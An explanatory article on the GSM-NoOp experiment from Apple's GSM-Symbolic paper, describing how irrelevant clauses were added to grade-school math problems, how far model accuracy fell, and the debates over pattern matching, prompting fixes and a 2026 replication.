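# Iman Mirzadeh's GSM-NoOp experiment: irrelevant clauses and the accuracy of language models

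## How the problems with an irrelevant clause were built

GSM-NoOp is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, each with one added statement that should not change the answer. In 2024 a team at Apple tested 25 large language models on these problems. Every model scored lower than on the original problems. Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by 65.7 for Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-mini. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took this as evidence that the models reproduce solution steps resembling ones in their training data rather than reasoning formally.

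The first author, Iman Mirzadeh, has been a machine-learning research engineer at Apple since May 2023. He previously completed a doctorate at Washington State University on continual learning (how to teach a network new tasks without wiping out the old ones). Four of his five co-authors also work at Apple, and the fifth, Hooman Shahrokhi of Washington State University, took part during an internship at the company. The team posted *GSM-Symbolic* as a preprint in October 2024, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, published a revised version in 2025.

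### GSM8K and the templates

GSM-NoOp started from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI researchers released in 2021 and described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The researchers hired people to write the problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Based on how often workers agreed on the answers, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain an error serious enough to invalidate them.

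By 2024 the best models answered nearly every question on this test correctly. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, scored 95.2 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues had two doubts about what such a score meant. The questions had been public for three years, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. And a fixed list of questions yields a single score, which doesn't show how much that score would change if somebody changed the names and numbers.

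Mirzadeh and colleagues used templates, which are problems with blanks for the names and numbers. They drew 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template. In the example they print, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, and she buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls came in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. In the template, "Sophie" becomes a blank for any common name, and "nephew" may turn into "cousin" or "brother". The four numbers become *x*, *y*, *z* and *total*, each with a range from which a program picks values. The values must satisfy *x* + *y* + *z* + *ans* = *total*, where *ans* is the number of balls. The worked solution contains the same blanks, so every new version comes with its own correct answer. Other templates often also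 need a divisibility condition to keep the answers whole numbers.

The team wrote 50 versions of each of 100 templates and named the resulting benchmark of 5,000 problems GSM-Symbolic. They divided it into 50 tests of 100 questions, with one version of every problem in each test, and reported the average accuracy and its spread across the tests.

The team used software to confirm that none of the original values remained in each template's text, that those values satisfied the template's conditions, and that filling the template with them gave the original answer. Reviewers then read ten random versions of each template, a fifth of the total. After running all the models, the team manually reviewed again any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

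The templates can produce larger numbers than the original problems. In the toy problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, compared with 62 and 14 in the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they had to widen the ranges somewhat to get enough valid versions. To see whether this mattered, they extracted the equations from the responses of Gemma2-9b-it, a Google model with nine billion parameters, and checked whether the two sides were equal. They were in 98.9 percent of cases on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on GSM-Symbolic. The team give no such count for GSM-NoOp, but its problems come from the same templates, so larger numbers probably explain little of the results there.

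Every model received its questions in the same format. The prompt began with an instruction to solve the problems step by step, as an expert would. Next came eight solved examples, called "shots", each showing its working before the final answer. The target question came last, followed by "Let's think step by step", so that the model would write out its working (its "chain of thought") before answering. In the main tests, the eight shots were ordinary GSM8K problems with no irrelevant clause. The team used greedy decoding for nearly all the models, which means the program always output the word or word fragment that the model rated most probable. OpenAI did not offer that setting for o1-mini and o1-preview, and those models' responses to an identical prompt varied.

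### Adding a clause that requires no operation

Mirzadeh and colleagues describe much more briefly how they turned GSM-Symbolic into GSM-NoOp. They write that they added "seemingly relevant but ultimately inconsequential statements" to the GSM-Symbolic templates. They named the statements "No-Op", programmers' shorthand for an instruction that does nothing, because the statements require no operation and so don't change the correct answer. They print three of the resulting problems with wrong answers from the models.

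In the best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The task is to find how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, a smaller counterpart of o1-preview, and Llama3-8B, Meta's open model with eight billion parameters, correctly calculated 88 for Sunday but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis, for a total of 185. The response from o1-mini includes a statement that the five need to be subtracted, but no reason.

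In the second problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of bond paper at $19, all given as current prices. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". He owes $162 for the erasers, $110 for the notebooks and $19 for the paper, or $291 in total. OpenAI's o1-preview instead cut each price by 10% and answered $261.90, which is what the same items would have cost a year earlier.

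In the third problem, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. Someone buys ten of each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The loaves cost $90 and the muffins $30, so the difference is $60, and the donation doesn't change what the buyer paid. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first. They compared the cost of seven loaves ($63) with that of eight muffins ($24) and answered $39.

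The arithmetic in these responses is correct, but the models used the wrong operations. Each wrong answer would be right for a similar question: how many kiwis of normal size Oliver has, what Liam would have paid last year, or how much more the remaining loaves are worth than the remaining muffins. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the same problem more generally, and mention that models often turned a statement about a "discount" into a multiplication regardless of context.

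The three clauses also differ in where they appear in the problem. The small kiwis are mentioned in passing in the story, before the question. The inflation and the donation are in the question itself, introduced by "assuming that" and "if", which in a school problem usually signal a condition the pupil has to apply. Critics have since argued that many clauses of this kind are ambiguous rather than irrelevant.

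### Clauses that do change the answer

The same paper contains two other sets of lengthened problems, and it is easy to mix them up with GSM-NoOp. These are GSM-Symbolic-P1 and GSM-Symbolic-P2 ("plus one" and "plus two"), which add one or two clauses that a solver has to use. There is also an easier set, M1, with one clause removed. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate all of them with the price of a 60-minute phone call:

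| Variant | Terms of the call | Cost of 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | $0.60 a minute throughout | 60 × 0.60 = $36 |
| GSM-Symbolic | $0.50 a minute after the first 10 minutes | 6 + 50 × 0.50 = $31 |
| P1 | also $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes | 6 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24 |
| P2 | also 25% off any bill above $10 | 24 × 0.75 = $18 |

Each added clause changes the answer, so a model that skipped one would be wrong. A No-Op clause for the same call might be that the phone company charged 10 percent less last year (an invented example, modeled on Liam's shopping). The call would still cost $31, so a model would be right to skip the clause.

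A fall in accuracy on P1 or P2 could occur simply because longer problems are harder. The paper includes no guarantee that each added clause adds exactly one step. In the phone-call problem, the P1 clause adds a third price band and shortens the second. GSM-NoOp holds the required steps fixed, so its results bear more directly on whether a model can tell which information matters.

This confusion also appears in the research literature. *LPDS* (2026), a paper on testing the robustness of language models, describes P1 and P2 as adding one or two irrelevant sentences, but the sentences they add are relevant. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, correctly describe P1 as a problem with an extra clause that requires an additional computation step.

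### What the paper leaves undocumented

Apple released the GSM-Symbolic templates and the problems generated from them online, but not GSM-NoOp. Qu and Gomes could therefore use the released GSM-Symbolic and P1 problems in their experiments, but had to re-create the No-Op problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, also had to work without the original No-Op problems.

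Nor do Mirzadeh and colleagues explain who wrote the clauses. As *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out, they leave open whether people or a language model composed them, and whether anybody audited the results. (The same post elsewhere refers to Apple's clauses as "hand-crafted", which may well be true but is a guess.)

The checks on the original templates do not establish that the added clauses are irrelevant. Comparing a template's answer with the GSM8K answer shows that the arithmetic survived the conversion, but the team kept the old answer on the assumption that the new clause was irrelevant. A person reading sample problems could notice a doubtful clause. The rule about questions that fewer than two models solve could also help find one, at least where nearly every model departs from the official answer. But the paper describes both procedures for GSM-Symbolic and does not mention whether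 the team repeated them for GSM-NoOp, or what a reviewer would have counted as irrelevant.

Other researchers have documented this step, so nothing about the task required leaving it out. A year and a half before the Apple paper, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced a comparable test, GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They picked 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. The sentences came from templates that independently varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it used the name of someone in the problem, and whether its number was of a plausible size (such as 5 or 6) or far out of range (such as 1,000 or 5,000). Combining these gave 58,052 examples. Readers who doubt that a given sentence is irrelevant can look up its type and how it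 was added.

Qu and Gomes had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, propose three candidate clauses for each template. A person chose one that did not affect the calculation and was plausible enough to distract. A program then fitted the chosen clause to the names and numbers in each version. Finally, Qu and Gomes read a random subset of the problems to check that they sounded natural, that the answer had not changed, and that the clause was not too easy to ignore.

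Those last two requirements conflict. A clause about the weather is safely irrelevant but would probably mislead no model, and a clause close enough to the calculation to mislead one is also more likely to affect the answer on some reasonable reading. Anyone writing No-Op clauses has to choose a point between the two, and the three printed problems are nearly the only evidence of what the original dataset chose. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* gave all three to a language model as a style guide for generating replacements. Two of the three attach the clause to the question, but nobody outside the original team can check whether the same proportion holds across GSM-NoOp.

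## How far accuracy fell, and whether worked examples helped

Mirzadeh and colleagues published scores for all 25 models, although the GSM-NoOp problems are not public. The main test used the eight ordinary worked examples and the step-by-step format described above. The team mentions that changing the number of examples made little difference in preliminary runs.

The table gives the results for five of the models. The GSM8K scores come from the full test set of 1,319 questions, and the other two are averages over the 50 tests. The last two columns are calculated from these scores and show each drop in percentage points and, in brackets, as a share of the starting accuracy.

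| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop from GSM8K | Drop from GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 65.7 (78%) | 62.7 (78%) |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 89.7 | 88.3 | 30.0 | 59.7 (67%) | 58.3 (66%) |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 32.1 (34%) | 31.8 (34%) |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 66.0 | 29.1 (31%) | 28.5 (30%) |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 17.5 (18%) | 15.3 (17%) |

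### What "up to 65%" means

The abstract reports performance drops of "up to 65%" across all state-of-the-art models. That figure is the largest drop from GSM8K in the study, measured in percentage points. It belongs to Phi-3-mini, which lost 78 percent of its accuracy. The drop was far smaller for the best models of the time, such as o1-preview, which lost 17.5 points and still answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly.

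GSM-Symbolic is a better baseline than GSM8K for measuring the effect of the irrelevant clause. The GSM-NoOp problems come from the same templates as GSM-Symbolic, so the added clause is the only systematic difference, while a comparison with GSM8K also includes any effect of the new names and numbers. The choice of baseline changes the drop by at most 3 points for the five models in the table, but by more for some weaker models. Phi-2, an older Microsoft model, scored 56.0 percent on GSM8K, 41.4 on GSM-Symbolic and 11.2 on GSM-NoOp, so about a third of its 44.8-point drop from GSM8K occurred without irrelevant clauses.

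A drop of 15 or 17 points is large for o1-preview, which rarely failed these problems without the irrelevant clause. Its error rate about tripled, from 7.3 percent on GSM-Symbolic to 22.6 percent on GSM-NoOp. GPT-4o's error rate rose about sevenfold, from 5.1 to 36.9 percent.

Extra length can't explain this. On GSM-Symbolic-P2, which adds two clauses that the solver has to use, o1-preview scored 94.0 percent, slightly above its GSM-Symbolic score. One clause that it had to ignore cost it far more than two that it had to apply. The other four models in the table also scored lower on GSM-NoOp than on P2, by between 19 and 33 points. (Some of the weakest models show the reverse. Mistral-7b-v0.1, a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, scored 5.5 percent on P2 and 16.2 on GSM-NoOp, probably because it could seldom complete the longer calculations at all.)

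Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that o1-preview was robust at every level of difficulty, and suggest that better training data and post-training may be the reason. They still conclude from GSM-NoOp that the o1 models share the limitations of the open ones. Like the open models, o1-preview turned irrelevant statements into operations, but it did so much less often. Later discussions sometimes leave o1-preview out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, for example, describes GPT-4o as the strongest model in the original study, although both o1 models beat it on GSM-NoOp.

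### Whether newer models fell further

The paper's chart of these drops covers 21 of the 25 models. According to its caption, more recent models declined more than older ones. The o1 models are an obvious exception, since they were among the newest in the study and o1-preview had the smallest drop on the chart.

Among the open models, the claim is often true in percentage points, but largely because the older models had less accuracy to lose. Gemma-7b-it, from Google's first Gemma series, scored only 29.3 percent on GSM8K and fell by 20.6 points, or 70 percent of its original accuracy. Its successor, Gemma2-9b-it, started much higher and fell by 63.0 points, or 74 percent. Of Microsoft's five Phi models, Phi-2 had the smallest drop in points but the largest proportional drop, at 80 percent, compared with 66 to 78 percent for the four newer models. Two Mistral models appear in both an older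 and a newer version, and in each case the newer version lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy.

The 17 open models on the chart lost between 59 and 81 percent of their GSM8K accuracy, with no clear trend by age. The four OpenAI models lost between 18 and 43 percent. The clearest divide is therefore between OpenAI's models and the open models, which were much weaker and had at most 27 billion parameters. The study can't separate the effects of size, training data and training method, because the models differ in all three at once.

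Some of the figures also look like clerical errors. The full results table in the ICLR version lists several models twice, once as a base model (trained only to continue text) and once as an instruction-tuned model (trained further to follow requests). For three of these pairs, Gemma-7b, Gemma2-9b and Llama3-8b, both versions have the same GSM-NoOp score, and the same standard deviation to two decimal places. Both versions of Llama3-8b, for example, are listed at 18.6 ± 3.86 on GSM-NoOp and 74.6 ± 2.94 on GSM-Symbolic, even though the base model scored 55.8 percent on GSM8K and the tuned one 76.0. Two different models would hardly ever agree this closely over 50 tests, so the team probably entered one model's results in both rows, and a later version of the preprint repeats the same figures. The study therefore contains at most 22 distinct GSM-NoOp results, not 25, though none of the five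 models in the table above is affected.

### The statistical dispute

Researchers have argued about the paper's statistics, but mostly about its GSM-Symbolic results. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), whose analysis also appeared on ICLR's 2025 blog track as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, treated each answer as a weighted coin flip, with one probability of success per model. On that assumption, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the 100 original problems. One, the base version of Llama3-8b, did significantly better, but its score is among the suspicious duplicates. On GSM-NoOp, the same test found that every model did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to a later version of the preprint. They rejected the coin-flip assumption, arguing that a solver who truly understands a problem should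 also solve every renamed version of it, so variation is a sign of poor understanding. But they conceded that their GSM-Symbolic results would not be significant on their critics' assumptions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic in eight. In four of the eight, the change was no longer significant once they controlled for the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. They did not study irrelevant clauses. The dispute is about the gap between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which is between 0.3 and 3.0 points for the five models in the table, and gives no reason to doubt that accuracy fell on GSM-NoOp.

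### Changing the worked examples

In the main test, none of the eight shots contained an irrelevant clause, so a model might have failed only because nothing in the prompt showed that a question could include irrelevant information. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran two more tests with the same GSM-NoOp questions but different shots.

In the NoOp-Symb test, all eight worked examples in the prompt were versions of the target question, taken from GSM-Symbolic. For the problem about Oliver's kiwis, the prompt would contain eight solved problems about somebody picking fruit on three days. The numbers would differ, but each solution would double the first day's number to get the third day's, then add up the three days. The target question would then have new numbers and the remark about the smaller kiwis. A model could answer it correctly by repeating the steps from the examples.

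In NoOp-NoOp, the shots were eight randomly chosen GSM-NoOp problems that differed from the target question. Each contained its own irrelevant clause and came with a correct answer that did not use it. These shots showed that a clause may be irrelevant, but not the steps for solving the target question.

The paper includes results for four models:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp, ordinary shots | NoOp-Symb | NoOp-NoOp |
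|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium (instruction-tuned) | 82.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-8b (instruction-tuned) | 74.6 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 (base) | 41.1 | 16.2 | 62.5 | 14.5 |
| Gemma2b (base) | 8.2 | 4.7 | 48.3 | 3.1 |

Neither set of worked examples helped Phi-3-medium or Llama3-8b much. When the prompt included eight solutions to the same problem, each model gained 1 point or less. When it instead included eight examples of ignoring irrelevant clauses, Llama3-8b's accuracy barely changed and Phi-3-medium's fell by almost 7 points.

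The two weaker models did no better under NoOp-NoOp either, but they did much better under NoOp-Symb. Mistral-7b-v0.1 rose from 16.2 to 62.5 percent, well above its 44.5 percent on GSM8K. Gemma2b, which solved only about one GSM8K problem in eight, solved nearly half of the GSM-NoOp questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this "a very notable observation" but don't explain it.

A likely explanation is that these two models copied. NoOp-Symb rewards a model for repeating the steps in the prompt and penalizes it for reacting to the new clause. Gemma2b was a poor solver of arithmetic problems, so it presumably did not reach 48.3 percent by working out which facts mattered. The stronger models evidently departed from the steps in the examples, since following them would have given the right answer. If so, NoOp-Symb is an awkward test for the pattern-matching account, because the models that did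 best on it were probably the ones that matched the pattern in the prompt most faithfully. (Mirzadeh and colleagues mean something broader by the term, namely matching to solutions from training, and the stronger models may have been doing that.)

The two models that improved are base models, while the two that did not are instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning might make a model more inclined to assume the user wants it to use everything in a question. But four models are too few to establish this, and the two groups also differed in how well they did arithmetic to begin with. Testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model would have helped, and the team had several such pairs.

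Mirzadeh and colleagues also do not report a control for NoOp-Symb, in which models would see the eight same-problem shots and then a target question without an irrelevant clause. A model that can copy the steps might score close to 100 percent on that control. If so, the clause would still have lowered Mistral's score a great deal, to 62.5 percent, and the gain over 16.2 percent would be mostly because the shots made the underlying problem easier.

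The team expected NoOp-Symb to make it clear that the extra information was irrelevant. Its shots show how to solve the problem, but none of them includes an irrelevant clause, so they don't show what to do with one. After eight nearly identical questions, a reader might even suppose that the one new detail in the ninth is there for a reason. NoOp-NoOp doesn't have this weakness, so its failure with all four models is better evidence that worked examples don't easily help.

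Mirzadeh and colleagues report neither test for the other 21 models. These include Phi-3-mini, the source of the headline figure, and all four OpenAI models. The paper therefore doesn't show whether o1-preview, whose accuracy fell least, would have recovered with better examples.

### Prompts that did help in 2023

In their conclusion, Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the problems they found "cannot be easily mitigated through few-shot learning or fine-tuning". Few-shot learning means learning from solved examples in the prompt. They describe GSM-IC, the 2023 benchmark of problems with one irrelevant sentence, as focused on prompting techniques, but argue that their own results point to a more fundamental issue.

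*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, the paper that introduced GSM-IC, did find a serious weakness in two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5, which were tested with several styles of prompt. Of the original problems that the models could solve with basic prompts, they could solve no more than 18 percent consistently, meaning with every irrelevant sentence tried. That is a severe standard, since each problem had about 580 versions on average and a single failure disqualified it.

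But the same researchers found remedies. One was to put an irrelevant sentence into the worked example. Their prompt contained a single example, about how many apples Elsa and Anna have together. They added that Liz has four peaches and left her out of the solution. This consistently improved accuracy, as did telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". A third remedy was self-consistency, which means sampling several solutions to the same question and taking the most common answer. With 20 samples per problem, at least one solution was correct 99.7 percent of the time. The models could therefore nearly always find the correct solution, even if it wasn't reliably the most common one.

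The example with Liz's peaches works on the same principle as NoOp-NoOp, yet it helped and NoOp-NoOp did not. The models and the number of examples differ, but the difference in clauses is probably more important. Many of the GSM-IC sentences are about things like a neighbor's shoe size, and a model that has seen one such sentence ignored can easily recognize another. In GSM-IC, sentences that shared words with the original problem also affected accuracy differently from those that didn't, while the size of the irrelevant number made little difference. The published No-Op clauses are about the items the solver has to count or price, so one example in which a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi doesn't help a model much in deciding whether to apply a discount.

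Mirzadeh and colleagues do not report trying the other two remedies on GSM-NoOp. The instruction would have required one more sentence in the prompt. Ivanova and colleagues recommended a similar experiment, in which researchers warn the model that some of the information might be irrelevant. The evidence for the claim about few-shot learning is two sets of worked examples tried on four models, and one set helped two of the models a great deal.

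### What the fine-tuning test measured

The evidence on fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of problem, is even more indirect. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 10,000 problems from 50 GSM-Symbolic-P1 templates, separate from the test templates, and trained Phi-3.5-mini on them for up to five passes. The model's accuracy rose slightly on P1 and fell on P2. In a related test of five models, including P1 problems in the prompt as worked examples did not raise accuracy on P2 either.

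Both experiments tested whether practice on easier problems helps with harder ones. Neither included GSM-NoOp questions in training or testing. Training on P1 would not obviously teach a model to ignore anything, because every clause in those problems matters, and it could conceivably make a model more likely to use an irrelevant clause. In their discussion of earlier work, Mirzadeh and colleagues write that fine-tuning on unseen distractions cannot resolve the difficulty, but they report no experiment in which they trained a model on distractions.

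Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training models on synthetic problems with strong distractors improved their performance, including on problems unlike those in the training set.

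## Pattern matching, or a reasonable reading of an odd question

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to a failure of reasoning. Their critics agree that models turn the extra clause into an operation, but argue that subtracting the small kiwis may be a sensible response to a strangely worded question.

### From wrong operations to pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process by which a person or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They stress novelty because a solver can also get the correct answer by recalling a memorized solution or imitating steps it has seen before. To tell whether a solver is reasoning, a researcher needs problems that differ from the training data in a way that matters.

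Mirzadeh and colleagues suppose that the word problems in the models' training data contained only the information needed to solve them, so that No-Op clauses make a problem unlike those the models learned from. A solver that had merely learned to turn each statement into an operation would do well on the training problems but fail when a statement required no operation. The models made mistakes of this kind. They subtracted the smaller kiwis, and they often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. The researchers suggest that the subtraction came from similar training problems in which it was correct. A problem in which five of the kiwis were rotten would be an example. They infer that the models probably look for the closest match in their training data and reproduce its steps. They grant that the models can match fairly abstract steps as well as wording, but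 argue that this still falls short of formal reasoning.

The team did not examine any model's training data, so their account of what it contained is a conjecture. The mistake also comes before the arithmetic. A solver has to decide whether a small kiwi counts before writing 44 + 58 + 88, and no rule of arithmetic settles that. GSM-NoOp therefore mainly tests how well a model translates English into arithmetic, and a model could get the translation wrong for reasons other than copying.

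Mirzadeh and colleagues are more cautious in some places than in others. In the abstract, they "hypothesize" that current models cannot reason genuinely, to explain the drop in accuracy on longer problems, before they mention irrelevant clauses. In the conclusion, they write that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to" pattern matching. But they also present as a finding that models convert statements into operations "without truly understanding their meaning", and write that GSM-NoOp "exposes a critical flaw" in the models' ability to understand mathematical concepts. These stronger statements are also interpretations, because the experiment measured only whether answers were correct.

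Mehrdad Farajtabar, the senior author, made a stronger claim in public. He wrote that the team had found "no evidence of formal reasoning" and that sophisticated pattern matching better explained the models' behavior, according to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*. He expected larger models and more data to produce better pattern matchers, but "not necessarily better reasoners".

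### Broader conclusions from Mirzadeh and Marcus

Mirzadeh gave a more theoretical argument on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode that Metacast's *GSMSymbolic paper* (2025) dates to March 19, 2025. According to VoiceRank's summary of the interview, he distinguishes intelligence from achievement, such as a high score on a benchmark. His example is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new chess strategies but could not use them outside the game. He contrasts it with human players, who extract principles such as "control the center" and apply them in other areas of life.

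Mirzadeh objects to language models because of how developers train them. The models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that comes next. In his view, a system trained this way cannot, by construction, reason beyond the distribution of its training data. He would measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns new things.

GSM-NoOp does not provide enough support for this argument. A training objective determines which outputs are rewarded, but a model might learn many different procedures for producing them, and some could work on unfamiliar problems. GSM-NoOp also mostly tests achievement in Mirzadeh's sense, since it scores a model that has finished training. The test with new worked examples is the closest the study comes to measuring how quickly a model learns.

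Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, calls GSM-NoOp "particularly damning" in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* and places it in a longer series of failures. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had reported similar problems with distracting material. Language models, including o1, also became less accurate at multiplication as the numbers got larger, whereas a calculator would not. Marcus concludes that nobody can build reliable agents on a system whose answer may change because of a few irrelevant words. He recommends neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules for manipulating symbols, as in algebra.

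His point about agents doesn't depend much on why the models fail. If an assistant silently leaves five kiwis out of an inventory, its user has the wrong number whether the assistant copied a familiar step or misjudged what the user meant. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real requests include irrelevant details. GSM-NoOp can't measure that, because every problem in it has one. The case for neurosymbolic AI is weaker, at least on this evidence. A symbolic component would calculate 44 + 58 + 88 − 5 correctly and get 185, but some other part of the system would still have to work out from the English that the 5 shouldn't be subtracted.

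### Why a listener might subtract the small kiwis

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, and so look for an interpretation that makes each remark relevant. *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post from the week after the Apple paper appeared, applies this idea to the question about Oliver's kiwis. If a friend asked the question in a pub, the blogger would take the friend to mean that size matters, perhaps because a proper kiwi has to be a certain size. The blogger would be suspicious of the same question in a test, but only because years of schooling have taught people that test questions follow peculiar rules.

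The wording of the problem strengthens this objection. Oliver picks double Friday's number, "but" five are smaller, and "but" usually qualifies what came just before. The irrelevant sentences in the older GSM-IC benchmark often lack any such connection. *DIMSUM* (2025), a paper on how the clauses of a math problem relate to one another, describes a GSM-IC sentence about a brother's shoe size as unconnected to the rest of the story, which makes the text awkward or even incoherent. A reader can easily discard a sentence like that, whereas the remark about the kiwis is part of the sentence that gives Sunday's count.

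Both explanations assume that the solver is used to problems in which every detail matters. If the model is copying familiar patterns, it applies a familiar operation whether or not the operation makes sense. If it is making a reasonable inference, it uses the clause because the questioner probably meant it to matter. Problems where no sensible interpretation would make the clause relevant can separate the two explanations, because only a model that is copying would still make mistakes on them.

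A model would subtract five if it were imitating problems about rotten fruit, but also if it thought the questioner wanted to count only full-sized kiwis, so the kiwi problem can't distinguish between the two explanations. 185 is hard to defend as the literal answer, since Oliver still has the small kiwis. The printed responses don't mention a minimum size or offer 190 as an alternative, as a careful person who noticed an ambiguity might. That counts somewhat against a deliberate interpretation, though a model's written working may not include everything that influenced its answer.

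In the problem about bread and muffins, one of the two printed responses does interpret the donation, subtracting the donated items to find the "effective cost of what you're actually keeping". The question doesn't ask for this, but it is an understandable guess about why someone would mention a donation.

The error on the school-supplies problem is much harder to excuse, because the listed prices are current and the question is what Liam should pay "now". If a solver were so sure the inflation figure mattered that it ignored "now" and treated the listed prices as last year's, it would have to raise them, and Liam would owe $291 ÷ 0.9, or about $323. The response from o1-preview instead lowers each price, labels the results "last year", and gives their total, $261.90, as the amount Liam should pay. A solver might reach that figure by guessing that the question was a garbled one about a discount,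 but the response mentions no such guess. It looks more like o1-preview turned a percentage into a multiplication without regard to meaning, which is what Mirzadeh and colleagues describe.

### Would a better prompt have fixed it?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, replied to the paper in October 2024. *ChatGPT's Name Bias and Apple's Findings on AI's Lack of Reasoning* summarizes his argument without naming him. He argued that many leading models are chat models, which developers train to handle messy requests, infer what the user wants and use everything the user provides. A student taking a math exam knows the setting, but a model's prompt may not specify it. Barak predicted that a prompt that made the setting clear would recover most of the lost accuracy.

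Chat training can't be the whole explanation, because base models, which have had no such training, also did much worse. The two base versions of Mistral's model lost 61 and 58 percent of their GSM-Symbolic accuracy on GSM-NoOp, and the two tuned versions lost 67 and 68 percent. Tuning may have made the problem somewhat worse, as Barak's argument would suggest, but most of the loss occurred without it. These results are also consistent with the more general argument from Grice, since base models learn from text by people who mostly mention what matters and could pick up the same expectation.

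The original prompt told the models that they were solving mathematical questions but didn't mention that some of the information might be useless. Worked examples with their own No-Op clauses conveyed this indirectly and didn't help, but Apple tried them only on small open models, whereas Barak was writing about leading chat models.

The blog post *The grice that damned LLMs* describes a test of something close to Barak's proposal on a free version of ChatGPT. The prompt presented the kiwi problem as part of an intelligence test and warned that such tests can include irrelevant information meant to mislead. ChatGPT called the remark about size irrelevant and answered 190. The post includes only one attempt at one problem, and none without the warning, so ChatGPT might have answered correctly anyway.

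Tests on GSM-IC, which has easier distractions, gave mixed results. In 2023, an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information helped Codex and GPT-3.5. But *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) found no consistent benefit from a similar instruction with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (2024) also describes the plain instruction as ineffective, and suggests this is because it doesn't identify which conditions to ignore. LLaMA-2 did better when it first extracted the relevant parts of the problem and then solved the shortened version. This raised accuracy by about 12 percent with randomly chosen distractions and 10 percent with distractions on the problem's topic. The model could evidently recognize many irrelevant sentences as a separate task, even though it often used them when it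 solved the problem directly.

None of these experiments tests Barak's prediction directly, and outsiders can't try his prompt on the original problems because they haven't been released. Farajtabar was more pessimistic about easy fixes, arguing in his posts about the paper that handling the variation in performance as problems get harder would probably take "exponentially more data". But his claim is about difficulty in general, not about how much a warning would help with a single irrelevant clause.

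A fair test would also need problems in which the extra clause matters, such as those in GSM-Symbolic-P1, because a model warned about misleading details might start to ignore useful ones. If the warning raised accuracy on GSM-NoOp but lowered it on P1, the model would only have changed its default assumption about whether extra details matter.

### The 2026 re-creation

The replication posted on LessWrong in 2026 changed the clauses instead of the prompt. Its team took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, and for each one had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant but plausible statement containing a number. Dropping malformed results left 945 problems. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, using the standard eight worked examples. For GPT-4o, they chose the version that was current when the Apple paper came out.

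On the full set of 945 problems, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. The team then had GPT-5.5 sort the added clauses into irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant ones, and it classified only 117, or 12.4 percent, as irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models scored 0 to 2 points lower with the added clause than without it, a difference the team could not distinguish from zero. The team concluded that it was reasonable for the models to treat the other clauses as if they might matter.

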